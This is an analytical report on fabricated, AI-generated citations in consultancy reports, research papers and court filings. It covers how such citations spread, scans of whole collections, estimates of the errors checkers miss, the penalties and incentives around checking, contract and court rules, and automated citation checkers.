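Once a respected firm has published a false source, other writers can copy it in good faith. GPTZero traced one of EY's references to a blog post on the website of Financial IT, a British financial technology magazine. The post, published about six months before EY's study, included the claim that more than $200 billion in loyalty points sit idle each year. Its list of sources included "McKinsey & Company: Loyalty Economics Report (2022)", which does not exist.

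EY's study contains the same reference, linked only to McKinsey's home page, and a nearly identical claim about unused points. Elsewhere, EY gave $200 billion as the value of all loyalty points, used and unused, citing a Forbes article that GPTZero also could not find. The two claims can't both be right, because EY also wrote that 30% to 50% of points go unused, so $200 billion in unused points would imply a total of at least $400 billion.

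The reference to the McKinsey report was more likely copied than generated separately by two language models, although the title is obvious enough that both could have produced it. The claims are worded almost alike, and Topaz and colleagues found that a model asked to fill the gap left by a fake reference usually generates a different one. It is unclear whether a person at EY or an AI tool with web search copied the reference.

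The Canberra Times referred to EY's study in an article that ran in more than 60 Australian newspapers. When GPTZero asked ChatGPT, Claude and Perplexity how long companies take to detect loyalty fraud, all three drew on the study. This shows that AI search tools repeat EY's claims, but it doesn't show that they cite the invented McKinsey report, because the question wasn't about that report. A reader who saw the $200 billion figure in EY's study would reasonably credit it to McKinsey and EY, and would have no way of knowing that it had earlier appeared on a blog.

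Copying also makes fakes harder to detect. Naddaf and Quill, in *The Growing Problem of Hallucinated Citations*, describe how Guillaume Cabanac, a computer scientist who studies fabricated papers, learned from Google Scholar that a dental journal had cited him for a work he did not recognize. Yin and colleagues found a growing number of Google Scholar entries that match no real publication and are listed only because papers cite them. Their audit accepted a reference as real if Google Scholar showed several papers citing the same title, so a fake copied by enough authors would have passed.

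### What the public record leaves out

In nearly all the known cases, somebody outside the firm found the error. The public record would look much the same if internal review worked well, so these cases are weak evidence that internal review catches very little.

Suppose one consultancy produces 1,000 drafts with invented sources and its reviewers catch 990, while another produces 20 such drafts and its reviewers catch 10. Each firm publishes ten flawed reports, and outside checkers find five of them. Both firms now have the same public record of five exposed reports, even though the first firm's reviewers caught 99% of its bad drafts and the second's caught only half.

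The claim that outsiders catch the errors is therefore partly true by construction. But a firm can still discover a mistake after publication, and would then normally have to issue a correction. Such cases are rare, which is some evidence that firms seldom recheck what they have released, although a firm could also replace a file on its website without telling anyone.

A firm could settle the matter by publishing the errors it catches, as one academic conference has done. *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (Badalova and Mayr, 2026) describes how the organizers of ACL 2026, a large conference on language technology, checked the final versions of accepted papers and reported that more than 100 of them cited literature that does not exist. A consultancy that announced something similar would look careless beside competitors that said nothing.

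### Scans of whole collections

Without the firms' own records, the closest we can get to an error rate is from scans of entire collections, where researchers also count the clean documents. The existing scans cover academic papers, and nobody seems to have published one of consultancy reports.

For *GPTZero finds 100 new hallucinations in NeurIPS 2025 accepted papers*, Shmatko, Adam and colleagues scanned 4,841 of the 5,290 papers accepted by NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. They confirmed 100 hallucinated citations in 51 or 53 papers, depending on which of their counts is used, or about 1.1% of those scanned. At least three reviewers had read each paper. Some of the citations were obviously fake. One gave its authors as "John Doe and Jane Smith", another as "Firstname Lastname and Others", and several had identifiers that ended in a row of Xs. Anyone could see that these are wrong, so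 the reviewers probably did not read the reference lists. According to Fortune (2026), the conference replied that a false citation does not necessarily invalidate a paper's content.

GPTZero has a commercial interest in this scan too, but academics with nothing to sell have found similar problems. Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026), in *HalluCitation Matters*, examined every paper from three language technology conferences and found 20 with hallucinated citations in 2024 and 275 in 2025.

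The largest scan of published journal articles is the audit by Topaz and colleagues, published in *The Lancet* in May 2026 (excerpted in beSpacific's *Fabricated citations*). They took 2,471,758 biomedical papers from the open-access archive PubMed Central, with about 125.6 million references, and checked the 97.1 million references that had an identifier. They counted a reference as fabricated if its identifier led to a different work and its title appeared in none of the main databases. They found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 papers. Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) reports that the share of papers with fabricated references rose from one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026. Topaz told ThePrint that 98.4% of the flagged papers remained uncorrected.

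Yin and colleagues estimated the rate of hallucinated references in four research repositories by measuring how many references failed to match a database. Some always fail because of typing errors or obscure sources, and this share was fairly stable until late 2022. The study treated any increase above that level as hallucination, without judging whether any single reference was fake. By August 2025 the excess was 0.21% of references in bioRxiv (biology), 0.27% in PubMed Central, 0.39% in arXiv (mainly physics, mathematics and computing) and 1.91% in SSRN (social sciences, law and the humanities). Consultants write mostly about the subjects in SSRN, but they may not make errors at the same rate.

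Both studies cover PubMed Central, but their estimates differ more than fortyfold. Yin's group's rate of 0.27% of references works out to about one invented reference in every seven papers, at about 51 references per paper. The *Lancet* audit implies about one in every 320 papers for 2025, if each affected paper had the audit's average of 1.4 fakes. Much of the gap is probably because Topaz's group skipped the 28.5 million references without an identifier, where fakes are most likely to be. Yin's method overcounts if anything besides invented references has made titles harder to match since 2022. The true rate is likely to lie between the two estimates.

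Scans can also flag genuine references as fake, so their counts are weak evidence until someone checks them by hand. *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (2026), a re-audit, withdrew the researchers' own earlier finding that 17% of citations in a set of AI survey papers could not be traced. Their software had run identifiers into the text that followed, lost the spaces in titles and mistaken fragments of tables for references. In *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), a study of research on computing education, software flagged 464 suspect references, of which manual checking confirmed 30.

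Even a perfect scan of published papers would not show how many invented references reviewers had caught. Measuring that requires documents from before and after a check, which Yin and colleagues examined in two settings. They first obtained 30,981 manuscripts that arXiv's moderators had rejected. These contained invented references at 4.5 times the rate of accepted manuscripts, but far fewer manuscripts were rejected than accepted, so an estimated 78.8% of all invented references still got through. The researchers also followed 2,241 biology preprints (papers posted before peer review) into journals and found that 85.3% of the invented references remained in the published versions.

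These are the best available figures on how many invented references a check before publication removes, but they have limits. The moderators screen for general quality and do not audit references. The 85.3% covers only published papers, so it leaves out any that editors rejected for containing invented references, and it may count some real but obscure works as invented. A partner at a consultancy, unlike a journal editor, can also ask the person who wrote the draft. But if peer review removes only about one invented reference in seven, a consultancy should want evidence before it assumes that its own review does better.

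Yin's group argues that science is the best case because it has indexes of nearly everything published, strong citation norms and several layers of review. The group says government reports and legal filings probably contain more errors. This is plausible but unmeasured, and large consultancies can afford editors that a lone researcher can't.

The scans suggest that the famous consultancy cases are unusual in how many of their references were bad. EY's and KPMG's reference lists were bad almost throughout. In the repositories, most of the growth came from papers in which fewer than a tenth of the references failed to match, and the affected NeurIPS papers had about two fakes each on average. An editor will choose a story about a report with 16 bad references over one about a report with a single fake. If consultancy reports resemble research papers, the typical flawed report has one or two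 invented sources and has never been in the news.

### Estimating what two searches both missed

If two people search a document separately, their results can be used to estimate how many errors remain unfound. Ecologists estimate the size of animal populations similarly, by marking the animals they catch, releasing them and seeing how many marked animals turn up in a second catch. *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026), a paper on a computer-checked proof, notes that software engineers also use the method to estimate how many defects remain after an inspection.

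Suppose one checker finds n₁ errors in a report, another finds n₂, and m errors appear on both lists. The overlap shows how thorough the second checker was. If she found m of the n₁ errors that the first checker had already identified, her recall (the share of real errors that a check finds) is about m/n₁. Her n₂ finds should then be the same share of all N errors in the report, so n₂/N = m/n₁, which gives

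N = n₁ × n₂ / m.

If one checker finds 40 errors, a second finds 30, and 12 errors are on both lists, the second checker found 30% of the first one's errors. The 30 errors she found are therefore about 30% of the total, which puts the total at about 100. Together the checkers found 40 + 30 − 12 = 58 different errors, so about 42 remain unseen. When the overlap is small, statisticians prefer a slightly corrected formula, (n₁ + 1)(n₂ + 1)/(m + 1) − 1, where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of errors each checker found and m is the number they share. It gives 97 here.

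The calculation is based on the assumption that an error found by one checker is no more likely than any other error to be found by the second. But some errors are easier to spot than others, and both checkers tend to find the easy ones. Say a report has 50 obvious errors and 50 subtle ones, and each checker has an 80% chance of finding any obvious error and a 20% chance of finding any subtle one. On average, each checker finds 40 obvious errors and 10 subtle ones, or 50 in all. Both find the same 32 obvious errors (50 × 0.8 × 0.8) and 2 subtle ones (50 × 0.2 × 0.2). The formula gives an estimated total of 50 × 50 / 34, or about 74 errors. The checkers have found 66 different errors between them, so they would conclude that about 8 remain, when the real number is 34.

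The estimate is too low because the obvious errors that both searches find inflate m, which is in the denominator. Some errors are also invisible to both searches. If two companies scan a report by looking up titles in databases, neither will notice when a real study does not support the claim it is cited for. Such errors add nothing to n₁, n₂ or m, so the estimate leaves them out.

False alarms make the estimate too high instead. If 10 of the second checker's 30 finds were real sources she had wrongly flagged, and none of them was on the first list, the correct estimate would be 40 × 20 / 12, or about 67 instead of 100. Ecologists have the same problem in genetic surveys, where a misread sample looks like a new animal that nobody ever catches again. The checkers therefore need to agree on what counts as an error and confirm each one before comparing lists. For example, GPTZero's 16 KPMG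 hallucinations would overlap poorly with a list that counted only nonexistent sources.

The best remedy for shared blind spots is to make the two searches as different as possible. *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* (2026) applies the method to AI agents whose activity logs have gaps, where one fault can delete the same records from several logs. It compares the logs with the state the agents left the system in, and the resulting range contained the true count in 269 of 277 runs. The researchers predicted that the method would fail with the logs alone. For a consultancy report, one search could be a database lookup and the other a specialist's reading of the cited works.

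The Australian welfare report nearly provided two independent lists of errors, one from Christopher Rudge's reading and one from a later check by the department's staff. But the staff began after the newspaper had sent them some of his findings, so the lists were not independent, and nobody seems to have published how far they overlapped. The academic scans don't provide two lists either. Yin's group and Topaz's group both searched PubMed Central, but Yin's group estimated a rate without deciding which references were fake, so there is no list to compare with the 4,046 in the *Lancet* audit.

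## What a producer gains by not checking, and the rules meant to change that

A client who reads a finished report usually can't tell whether anyone checked its sources. Economists call such a product a credence good. Michael Darby and Edi Karni's *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (1973) introduced the idea to describe qualities that a buyer cannot cheaply judge even after the purchase. A shopper can see a coat's colour before buying it and learn how warm it is by wearing it. But a patient whose surgeon has removed an appendix feels the same afterwards whether or not the appendix was diseased.

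Darby and Karni were mainly interested in fraud, such as a mechanic replacing a part that still works, but a producer can skip a citation check without intending to deceive anyone. Skipping the check saves some hours, the document looks the same, and the client pays the same fee. Citations are an unusual credence good, though, because a client could look up many of them without special expertise, as the Australian department's staff did after a newspaper asked about the errors.

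The producer may still worry about getting caught. In *Crime and Punishment* (1968), the economist Gary Becker assumed that offenders weigh their gain against the penalty and the chance of incurring it. In the simplest version of his theory, deterrence equals the penalty times the chance of getting caught, so a large penalty that few offenders incur can deter as well as a small penalty that most offenders incur.

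### The cost of checking 45 citations

Not checking pays when

C > q × d × L,

where C is the cost of checking, q is the chance that the draft contains an error, d is the detection probability (the chance that an outside checker finds and reports an error, given that there is one) and L is what the producer then loses.

Suppose a document has 45 citations, and an employee whose time costs $200 an hour needs 15 minutes to check each one. Checking them all takes 11.25 hours and costs $2,250. Let q be 43%, the chance that at least one of the 45 citations is fake at GPT-4o's lowest fabrication rate. These inputs are assumptions, and another firm's figures could differ greatly.

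If the only penalty is a $5,000 fine, an unchecked draft costs the producer an average of 0.43 × $5,000 = $2,150, even if outsiders find every error. That is $100 less than the $2,250 check, so skipping the check saves money. If the producer stands to lose $100,000, checking saves money once the probability of detection exceeds 2,250 / 43,000, or about 5%. That threshold assumes the check finds every bad draft, and it would rise to about 6.5% if the check found only 80% of them.

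These figures understate how much the type of check matters. Looking up whether a source exists might take a minute, so 45 lookups would cost $150, and even a $5,000 fine with a 7% chance of detection would justify them. Cost is therefore a poor excuse for citing a non-existent case. Misrepresented sources are a harder problem, because someone has to read the source to find the error and outsiders are less likely to notice it.

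Better drafting tools also weaken the incentive to check. If a model invented only one citation in 1,000, a document with 45 citations would have a 4.4% chance of containing a fake. Even with $100,000 at stake, the full check would save the producer money only if outsiders caught more than half of the fakes. A producer that stopped checking for this reason would also stop catching cases where a model misrepresents a source, which current models with search still do fairly often.

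The producer does not always bear the cost of checking. A law firm that bills by the hour may be able to charge the client for time spent checking citations, whereas a consultancy on a fixed fee pays for that time out of its own fee.

Few people do this calculation before sending out a document. They act on a rough sense of the risk, which may be badly wrong. The K&L Gates lawyers in *Lacey* believed that the Ellis George partner had already checked his citations, so the chance of an error seemed close to zero. A larger fine would have done little to change their minds. The lawyer in *Noland* thought he had found an easier way to check. According to Mixon's *Four AIs, 21 fabrications, one $10,000 sanction*, he ran his ChatGPT-assisted brief through Claude, Gemini and Grok, but 21 fake quotations still reached the court.

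### Why large firms should want to check

A large firm risks losing contracts worth far more than a fine. The Department of Finance's *Use of consultants* (2026) puts the Australian government contracts awarded to Deloitte in 2024–25 at A$336.4 million. The firm's final report on the welfare system had roughly 140 reference entries, so checking them all at 15 minutes each and A$200 an hour would have cost about A$7,000. Suppose the scandal cost Deloitte just 1% of a year's government contracts, or about A$3.4 million. Again assuming a 43% chance of an error, the check would have been worthwhile even if an error had only a 0.5% chance of being detected.

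Some failures would happen even if every large firm checked sensibly. A firm that releases thousands of documents will let a few bad ones through, and the public record consists of those few. But in *Lacey* nobody checked the outline's citations, and Deloitte's chief executive conceded that her firm had not followed its own review processes. A firm with so much to lose would not have chosen to skip these steps.

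The likely explanation is that the firm's interests differ from those of the employee who would do the checking. The employee gives up an evening to check citations, while the partners bear most of the loss if nobody does. A checked draft looks like an unchecked one, so the partners can't easily tell whether the check took place, which in effect makes it a credence good inside the firm too.

Courts often make the firm or the person who signed the filing pay the penalty. ABA Journal's *Lawyer, law firm sanctioned for citing fake case in lead poisoning lawsuit* describes a motion for the Chicago Housing Authority that cited a fake case. An Illinois judge ordered the firm, Goldberg Segalla, to pay $49,500 and the partner who signed the motion to pay $10,000. Danielle Malaty, the lawyer who reportedly admitted using ChatGPT without checking the result, paid nothing in that case. In *Lacey*, Wilner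 ordered the two firms to pay about $31,100 and did not penalize any of the lawyers individually.

People who skip the check can still suffer for it. Goldberg Segalla fired Malaty, and losing a job is surely worse than spending 11 hours on citations. But the threat of being fired deters an employee only if she expects somebody to find the error. Someone who has skipped the check before without trouble may not expect that, and firing her afterwards does little to change it. When the partner responsible for Deloitte's welfare report was leaving, the Greens senator Barbara Pocock objected that removing one person would not change the firm's culture, according to an Australian Financial Review article reposted by Media Dragon (2025).

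### What producers have actually paid

Most early penalties were close to the $5,000 in the example. In April 2025, according to Bloomberg Government, Magistrate Judge Lee Dunst wrote that sanctions tended to range from $1,500 to $5,000. That December, a federal court in Oregon fined a lawyer $15,500, partly because he had not been candid or apologetic enough.

Some courts imposed larger amounts in 2026. In *Whiting v. City of Athens*, a federal appeals court fined two Tennessee lawyers $15,000 each over briefs with more than two dozen fake or misrepresented citations (LawSites, *Sixth Circuit Slaps Steep Sanctions on Two Lawyers for Fake Citations*, 2026). It also ordered them to pay their opponents' full legal fees for the appeal and double costs. A federal court in Alabama ordered Franklin Eaton to pay the opposing lawyers $55,597 for the time they had spent on his misstatements of law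 (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026). But in February 2026 the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, fined a lawyer only $2,500 in *Fletcher v. Experian Information Solutions* (opinion by Chief Judge Jennifer Elrod, 2026).

The table below shows how likely detection must be for each payment to justify the $2,250 check, given a 43% chance of an error.

| Payment | Case | Checking pays if the detection probability exceeds |
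|---|---|---|
| $2,500 | *Fletcher* | Never pays |
| $5,000 | *Mata* | Never pays |
| $15,000 (each lawyer, without the fees) | *Whiting* | 35% |
| $15,500 | The Oregon case | 34% |
| $31,100 | *Lacey* | 17% |
| $55,597 | Eaton's case in Alabama | 9% |
| $59,500 | The Illinois case | 9% |

Nobody knows the detection probability, d, in litigation. Clio's *AI Hallucinations in Legal Filings*, a page from a company that sells software to lawyers, counts about 955 documented hallucination cases among roughly 40 million American court cases filed since the start of 2023, or about one in 41,000. That rate can't be used for d, because most of those cases presumably contained no AI error. Even if outsiders had caught only 5% of the flawed cases, there would have been about 19,000 flawed cases, fewer than one in 2,000 of all those filed.

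Lawyers also risk more than these payments. Eaton's judge sent her order to the Alabama State Bar and recommended that it find him incompetent to practise law, which could end his career. Clients can lose too. In *Lacey*, Wilner refused to order the disclosure that the lawyers had sought in their brief, though they said that real cases supported their argument.

Consultancies have paid less relative to their size. Deloitte returned less than a quarter of its fee for the Australian report. EY and KPMG withdrew marketing studies that no client had paid for, so they had no fee to refund. The main financial threat to a consultancy is losing future work, and the Australian figures don't yet show that Deloitte has lost any because of the scandal. The Department of Finance lists 94 consultancy contracts for Deloitte in 2024–25, worth A$47.1 million, and 26 in the second half of 2025, worth A$11.8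 million. EY, which had no comparable scandal in Australia at the time, won A$39.0 million and A$10.3 million in the same periods. Each firm's half-year total was about a quarter of its total for the previous full year. KPMG won more in those six months than in all of 2024–25. This is weak evidence either way, because one large contract can change such totals and the news about Deloitte broke almost two months into the half-year.

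The government could impose a much larger loss. Bloomberg Law's *Australian Lawmakers Question Deloitte and KPMG on AI Misuse* (2025) reports that in December 2025 the Department of Finance was reviewing Deloitte's listing as an approved supplier. The department's *Integrity in Procurement* (2026) describes an earlier case in which it suspended the research company McNair yellowSquares from its main consulting panel for about a year. A report commissioned by McNair attributed the incidents to an employee acting outside company policy, much as law firms have explained their AI errors. McNair still had to satisfy the department that it had fixed the problem, and its changes included stronger data validation and spot checks by supervisors.

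### Candor after discovery

The size of a penalty depends partly on what the lawyer does after somebody finds the error. Feldman reviewed 100 of the most recent resolved American cases involving lawyers, starting from Charlotin's database. Nearly every serious error led to a serious consequence, which can include a fine, suspension or disciplinary referral. Serious consequences were much more common when the lawyer misled the court, blamed someone else or made further errors after receiving notice, and much less common when the lawyer promptly admitted the mistake.

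Candor may not explain the whole difference. A lawyer with one fake citation will probably find it easier to confess than a lawyer with twenty. Feldman's review also covers only cases that produced a court decision, so it leaves out lawyers who corrected a filing so quickly that no judge had to rule on it. Counting them might make candor look even more effective.

In *Fletcher*, Elrod wrote that the court would probably have imposed a lesser sanction on Heather Hersh if she had accepted responsibility. The judges had listed 16 fabricated quotations and five other serious misrepresentations in a brief she signed. She replied that she had relied on "publicly available versions of the cases", but the judges searched the summaries on the free legal sites she named and found none of the quotations. When they asked directly about AI, she admitted using it, but they did not believe her claim that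 she had used it only to organize her arguments and shorten paragraphs.

A lawyer who knows that an apology will reduce a $5,000 fine to a warning has less reason to check the brief. It makes more sense to reserve most of this leniency for lawyers who report an error before anyone else finds it, because they reveal errors that might otherwise have stayed hidden. A lawyer who confesses after the opponent has listed the fakes mainly saves the court from having to hear arguments about them.

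### Have larger sanctions reduced the errors?

Penalties and the number of known cases both rose during 2025. In December, Bloomberg Government reported that about 90% of the 712 decisions then in Charlotin's database dated from that year. He was adding five or six a day by then, up from two or three in September. In February 2026, Elrod wrote that the problem was "getting worse—not better". The quarterly number of new entries then fell during 2026. Sanctions may have deterred lawyers, but drafting tools may also have improved, or judges may have stopped writing about every fake citation.

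Comparing lawyers with people who represent themselves helps to separate these explanations. Better AI tools should reduce errors in both groups, while sanctions should affect lawyers more, since they have a licence to lose and are more likely to know about the rulings. In early March 2026, eDiscovery Today's *Hallucinations by US Lawyers Aren't as Bad as You Think* counted 257 American cases in the database caused by lawyers alone and 412 caused by people without a lawyer. By 10 October, Vaquill's counts were 587 and 885. Lawyers therefore accounted for 38% of the cases in March and about 41% of those added afterwards.

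Lawyers' share should have fallen if sanctions were deterring them. The comparison shows no sign of this, but it could easily miss a modest effect. The two counts may classify shared responsibility differently, and courts decide many cases months after the filing, so some of the new entries concern briefs written before the largest awards.

Hersh's history shows that a mild response can have little effect. In June 2025 a magistrate judge found that she had acted recklessly in another case but did not fine her, saying he trusted that she had learned the importance of diligence and candor. As her firm's managing attorney, she swore that the firm had taken steps to reinforce professional standards. About three months later she filed the *Fletcher* brief, which appealed a sanction imposed on another lawyer at her firm for not investigating a client's claims before suing.

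Riana Pfefferkorn told Bloomberg Government that it might take a "ruinous" fine to get lawyers' attention. In Becker's terms, a higher penalty can make up for a low chance of getting caught. But courts usually have to fit the sanction to the conduct, and a lawyer working alone may not be able to pay $100,000. It also seems unfair to ruin one person for a mistake that many others made without getting caught.

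### Certification and verification rules

Courts have also tried to prevent citation errors by requiring filers to certify their work. After *Mata*, the Fifth Circuit proposed a rule that would have required anyone filing a document to certify either that they had not used generative AI or that a person had checked the AI-generated text for accuracy. The court received 13 comments, and many of the commenters argued that lawyers already had a duty to give courts accurate information. The court dropped the proposal and posted a reminder of that duty on its website.

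Later events don't show whether the rule would have helped. In *Fletcher*, Elrod listed 11 decisions by trial courts in the region about lawyers' hallucinated citations, and still concluded that the existing rules were "well equipped" for such cases. The existing rules may well be adequate for punishing these errors, but the court had predicted that they would also be enough to deter them.

Some courts and judges have issued standing orders, which set rules for every case before them. In April 2026 a federal magistrate judge in Texas ordered filers to certify any use of AI and said he would assume that a filing without the certification involved none (Davis, 2026). Violating the order can lead to fines or dismissal of the case. The federal court for southern Texas issued a milder order in May 2025, cautioning lawyers and self-represented litigants against using AI without checking its output.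 Two months later one of its judges, Marina Garcia Marmolejo, sanctioned a lawyer whose brief cited only one real case, which his opponent had supplied. The lawyer may have filed the brief before the court issued its order, so the case is little evidence of whether the order worked.

An AI disclosure helps the judge and the opponent decide which filings to check more closely, so it could raise the chance that errors are caught. It would not have helped in *Lacey*, where the K&L Gates lawyers could honestly have certified that they had not used AI. Disclosure also becomes less useful as AI spreads, because a notice that appears on nearly every brief no longer helps readers choose which ones to check.

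Florida has abandoned this approach. Several local courts had required filers to disclose AI use and certify accuracy, which created a patchwork of obligations, according to the Supreme Court of Florida's *In re: Representations by Signers of Filings* (2026). The order, issued on 28 May, bars local courts from imposing such requirements. It also amends the state's rules so that anyone who signs a filing represents that the legal authorities in it "exist and are accurately cited". The new rule took effect on 15 June, applies to people without lawyers too, and allows sanctions from a reprimand to dismissal.

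The Florida rule does not mention AI, so nobody has to establish how a fake citation got into a brief. A signer represents that there are good grounds for the document only "to the best of the signer's knowledge", but the statement about authorities is stricter because it lacks that qualifier. It is less clear whether a real case cited for something it does not say counts as "accurately cited". The corrected *Leiske* brief, which cited real cases for invented law, would raise that question.

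There seems to be no evidence yet on the Florida rule's effect. A researcher could compare how the number of fake citations changed in Florida after June 2026 with how it changed in states that kept their rules the same. But judges newly given explicit power to punish fake citations may also look harder for them, so known cases could rise even if the rule works.

### Do existing duties suffice?

Opponents of new rules point out that lawyers have always had to verify what they file. Mixon, who manages the attorneys at the California appeals court that decided *Noland*, makes the same point about that ruling. Clio argues that rules written for AI will become outdated, and that lawyers need to follow the existing ones. *Whiting* supports this view, because the court imposed severe penalties without finding that anyone had used AI, and emphasized that a lawyer must personally read and verify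 every citation, whatever its origin.

The existing duties did not prevent the errors, and a certification requirement could fail for the same reason, because a lawyer who signs a brief without opening the cases can sign a certificate just as easily. In the model, certification does not change the cost of checking or the detection probability. It can raise the loss by adding a false statement to the original mistake, and it can remind people of the risk. The reminder is probably most useful to people without lawyers, who often don't know that AI invents cases.

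A better reason for Florida's rule is that it replaces many local requirements with one and makes the sanctions explicit. It may save lawyers trouble even if it prevents few errors. The case for a new duty would be strongest if somebody could check compliance before the filing went in. For example, a rule could require filers to attach every cited decision or a working link to it, which they could not easily do for a decision that does not exist.

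### Terms in consulting contracts

Consultants have no equivalent of the general duty that lawyers owe to courts, so a client has to write its expectations into the contract. Australia had begun to do this before the Deloitte scandal. The Australian Government Solicitor's *Legal update no. 327* (2025) describes model clauses, published that March, which required suppliers to get approval for using AI, check its output for accuracy and keep detailed records. It gives a consultant preparing reports with AI as an example of when the clauses were meant to be used. But they were optional, and the employment department had hired Deloitte three months before they were published.

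The government strengthened the terms after the scandal. Oberon Review's *New AI plan for the APS sets out expectations for contractors* describes a plan from November 2025 under which firms on the two main panels for consultants and contract staff must declare any planned use of AI when they quote for work. The government also promised clauses making suppliers fully responsible for their work whether or not they use AI. The Digital Transformation Agency's *Appendix A*, a timetable for the plan, scheduled the panel changes for the end of 2025 and changes to the government's standard contracts for early 2026.

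The Department of Finance told agencies by email that the new panel documents let each agency choose whether to allow AI. If an agency allows it, the supplier must explain which systems it will use and how, use only those the agency approves, check their output and keep detailed records.

These terms would have changed some parts of the Deloitte case. According to Deloitte (2025), its team turned to AI for the citations just before issuing the documents, so a declaration made when the firm quoted for the work might not have mentioned it. The approval clause would have helped more, because the department had approved an AI tool only for analysing code. Using other AI tools on the citations would have breached the contract even if every citation had been correct, and the department could then have demanded its money back without arguing about whether the report was of professional quality.

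The clause on quality checks seems weaker. Deloitte said it had reviewed the output, and a firm could say the same under the new terms. A client that wants real checking would have to specify it, for example by requiring a named person to open every cited source and record the page that supports the claim.

Records could show whether this happened, provided the client can still demand them after the errors are discovered. The law firm King & Wood Mallesons warns in *The DTA's model AI clauses* that the March 2025 clauses require a supplier to provide its records only while it is using AI to deliver the service. That duty would probably have lapsed by the time the newspaper published its first story about Deloitte's report, seven weeks after the date on the final version.

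Other Australian rules rely on the supplier to report its own failures. Since May 2023, a clause in standard government contracts has required firms to notify the client of significant events, including matters that could harm the government's reputation. In its letter of 2 September, when the story had been in the news for 11 days, Deloitte told the Department of Finance that it did not consider the flawed report, the press coverage or its own findings to have a material adverse impact under that clause. A firm judging its own conduct has an obvious reason to decide that nothing serious has happened.

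A supplier code of conduct, in force since July 2024, allows agencies to exclude firms or cancel contracts, and new procurement rules from November 2025 require agencies to consider a supplier's ethics. The finance minister must tell the Senate about breaches of the code on consultancy contracts worth at least A$2 million. The first three reports listed none, but they would not have included a breach on the A$440,000 welfare review. According to The Greens, finance officials called Deloitte's behaviour "troubling" but did not call it unethical. The party wants the government to have the power to ban suppliers from its work for up to five years.

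The American government has moved more slowly. Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh* describes a draft clause from March 2026 that would have made contractors disclose, within 30 days of winning a contract, every AI system they used. The GSA rewrote the clause and asked for comments again in June. The new version addresses safeguards for data in language models, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026). Those safeguards have little to do with whether a consultant's sources exist.

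### Paying the person who finds the error

A fine for a fake citation goes to the court. The opposing lawyer who found the citation gets none of it, and her client has paid for the hours she spent looking. A court can return that money through fee shifting, which means ordering the party at fault to pay the other side's legal costs. Bloomberg Government attributes the largest awards over AI errors to opposing lawyers realizing they could ask for fee shifting.

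Even so, fee shifting doesn't make speculative checks of an opponent's brief profitable. Suppose a lawyer spends $2,250 on a check that has a 43% chance of finding a fake citation, and the court repays the full amount if she finds one. On average she recovers $968, so she would need an award of about 2.3 times her costs to break even on fees alone. Her main reason to check is still that finding a fake citation may help her client win, and a few quick lookups are much cheaper than a full check.

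Fee shifting gives an opposing lawyer a stronger reason to keep looking after she has found one fake citation, because fakes tend to occur together and the court is now likely to make the other side pay for her time. In the Illinois case, the firm admitted one fake citation, and the plaintiffs' lawyers then searched its earlier filings and found several more (Above the Law, 2025). HeplerBroom's *Fake Law, Real Trouble* reports that the plaintiffs' own motion for sanctions included a quotation about candor from an Illinois Supreme Court decision that ChatGPT had invented.

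It also gives the finder a reason to go to the judge. Clio recommends considering a private warning to the other side first, and describes a lawyer who gave one as a courtesy. Her opponent threatened her with sanctions if she was making it up, then filed a corrected brief about a week later without acknowledging the mistake. The correction protected the court, but she received nothing for her time, and no ruling recorded what he had done.

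The court in *Noland* refused to award fees to opposing lawyers who had not reported the fabrications, though ABA Journal quotes it as having "no doubt" that such an award would be appropriate in some cases. Clio describes the refusal as a finding that the lawyers should have caught the errors. But the court cited their failure to report the errors, and McGuireWoods' *California Appellate Court Issues $10K Sanctions in State's First Published Opinion* (2025) notes that this was only part of the reason.

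Refusing the award makes sense if its purpose is to pay for finding fakes, since these lawyers had found none and spent nothing looking. The ruling also gives other lawyers a reason to look up the cases cited against them. But the lawyer who filed 21 false quotations paid less because his opponents had been careless too. A court could avoid this by refusing the award and adding a similar amount to the fine.

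Consulting contracts have no equivalent of fee shifting that would make a firm pay the costs of outsiders who find errors in its work. Deloitte's refund went to the department that had accepted the report, and Christopher Rudge, who found the errors, had no claim to any of the money.

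## How accurately software can check a citation

Software that could replace a $2,250 manual check for a few dollars would make checking worthwhile even for a producer with little fear of getting caught. Such tools exist, and some are free. In recent tests they have been good at detecting nonexistent cases, but much worse at detecting when a real case does not support the argument. They also flag many sound citations.

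### The steps of an automated check

The software first has to find the citations and split each one into parts such as title, authors and year. This is difficult with a PDF, where a reference can run across two columns. Li, Lin and Ma (2026), in *Source or It Didn't Happen*, built a checker for academic references called CiteTracer. A rule-based parser read the authors correctly in 85.6% of references, and adding a language model that reread the text raised this to 98.2%. When the software misreads an author's name, the reference doesn't match the catalogue, and this looks like the writer's mistake. The software can also skip references entirely. *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* withdrew an earlier audit that had extracted nothing from 16 of its 50 papers. A more careful second audit found 13 fabricated references, 9 of them in those 16 papers.

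Next, the software looks up each citation in a database. LawNext (2025) describes LawDroid's CiteCheck AI, a tool for lawyers that searches CourtListener and applies an 80% confidence threshold to the matches. With a strict threshold, software flags real works whose citations contain typing errors, but with a loose one it accepts fakes that resemble real works, as many do. In the second audit, the software at first classed 8 of the 13 fakes as partial matches because their titles were close to real ones. One reference gave the correct identifier for a well-known AI paper, Self-Refine, but listed invented authors and added "with GPT-4" to the title. A tool that tested only whether the identifier worked would have passed it.

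The software has to open the source for the remaining steps. The text may be behind a paywall, or the free copy may lack page numbers.

Software can check a quotation by searching the cited text for the quoted words. But lawyers often shorten quotations or change a word in brackets, so requiring an exact match causes false alarms. A search also doesn't show whether the words come from the court's ruling or from a judge's dissent. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) points out that a dissent and a controlling statute do not support the same kind of claim.

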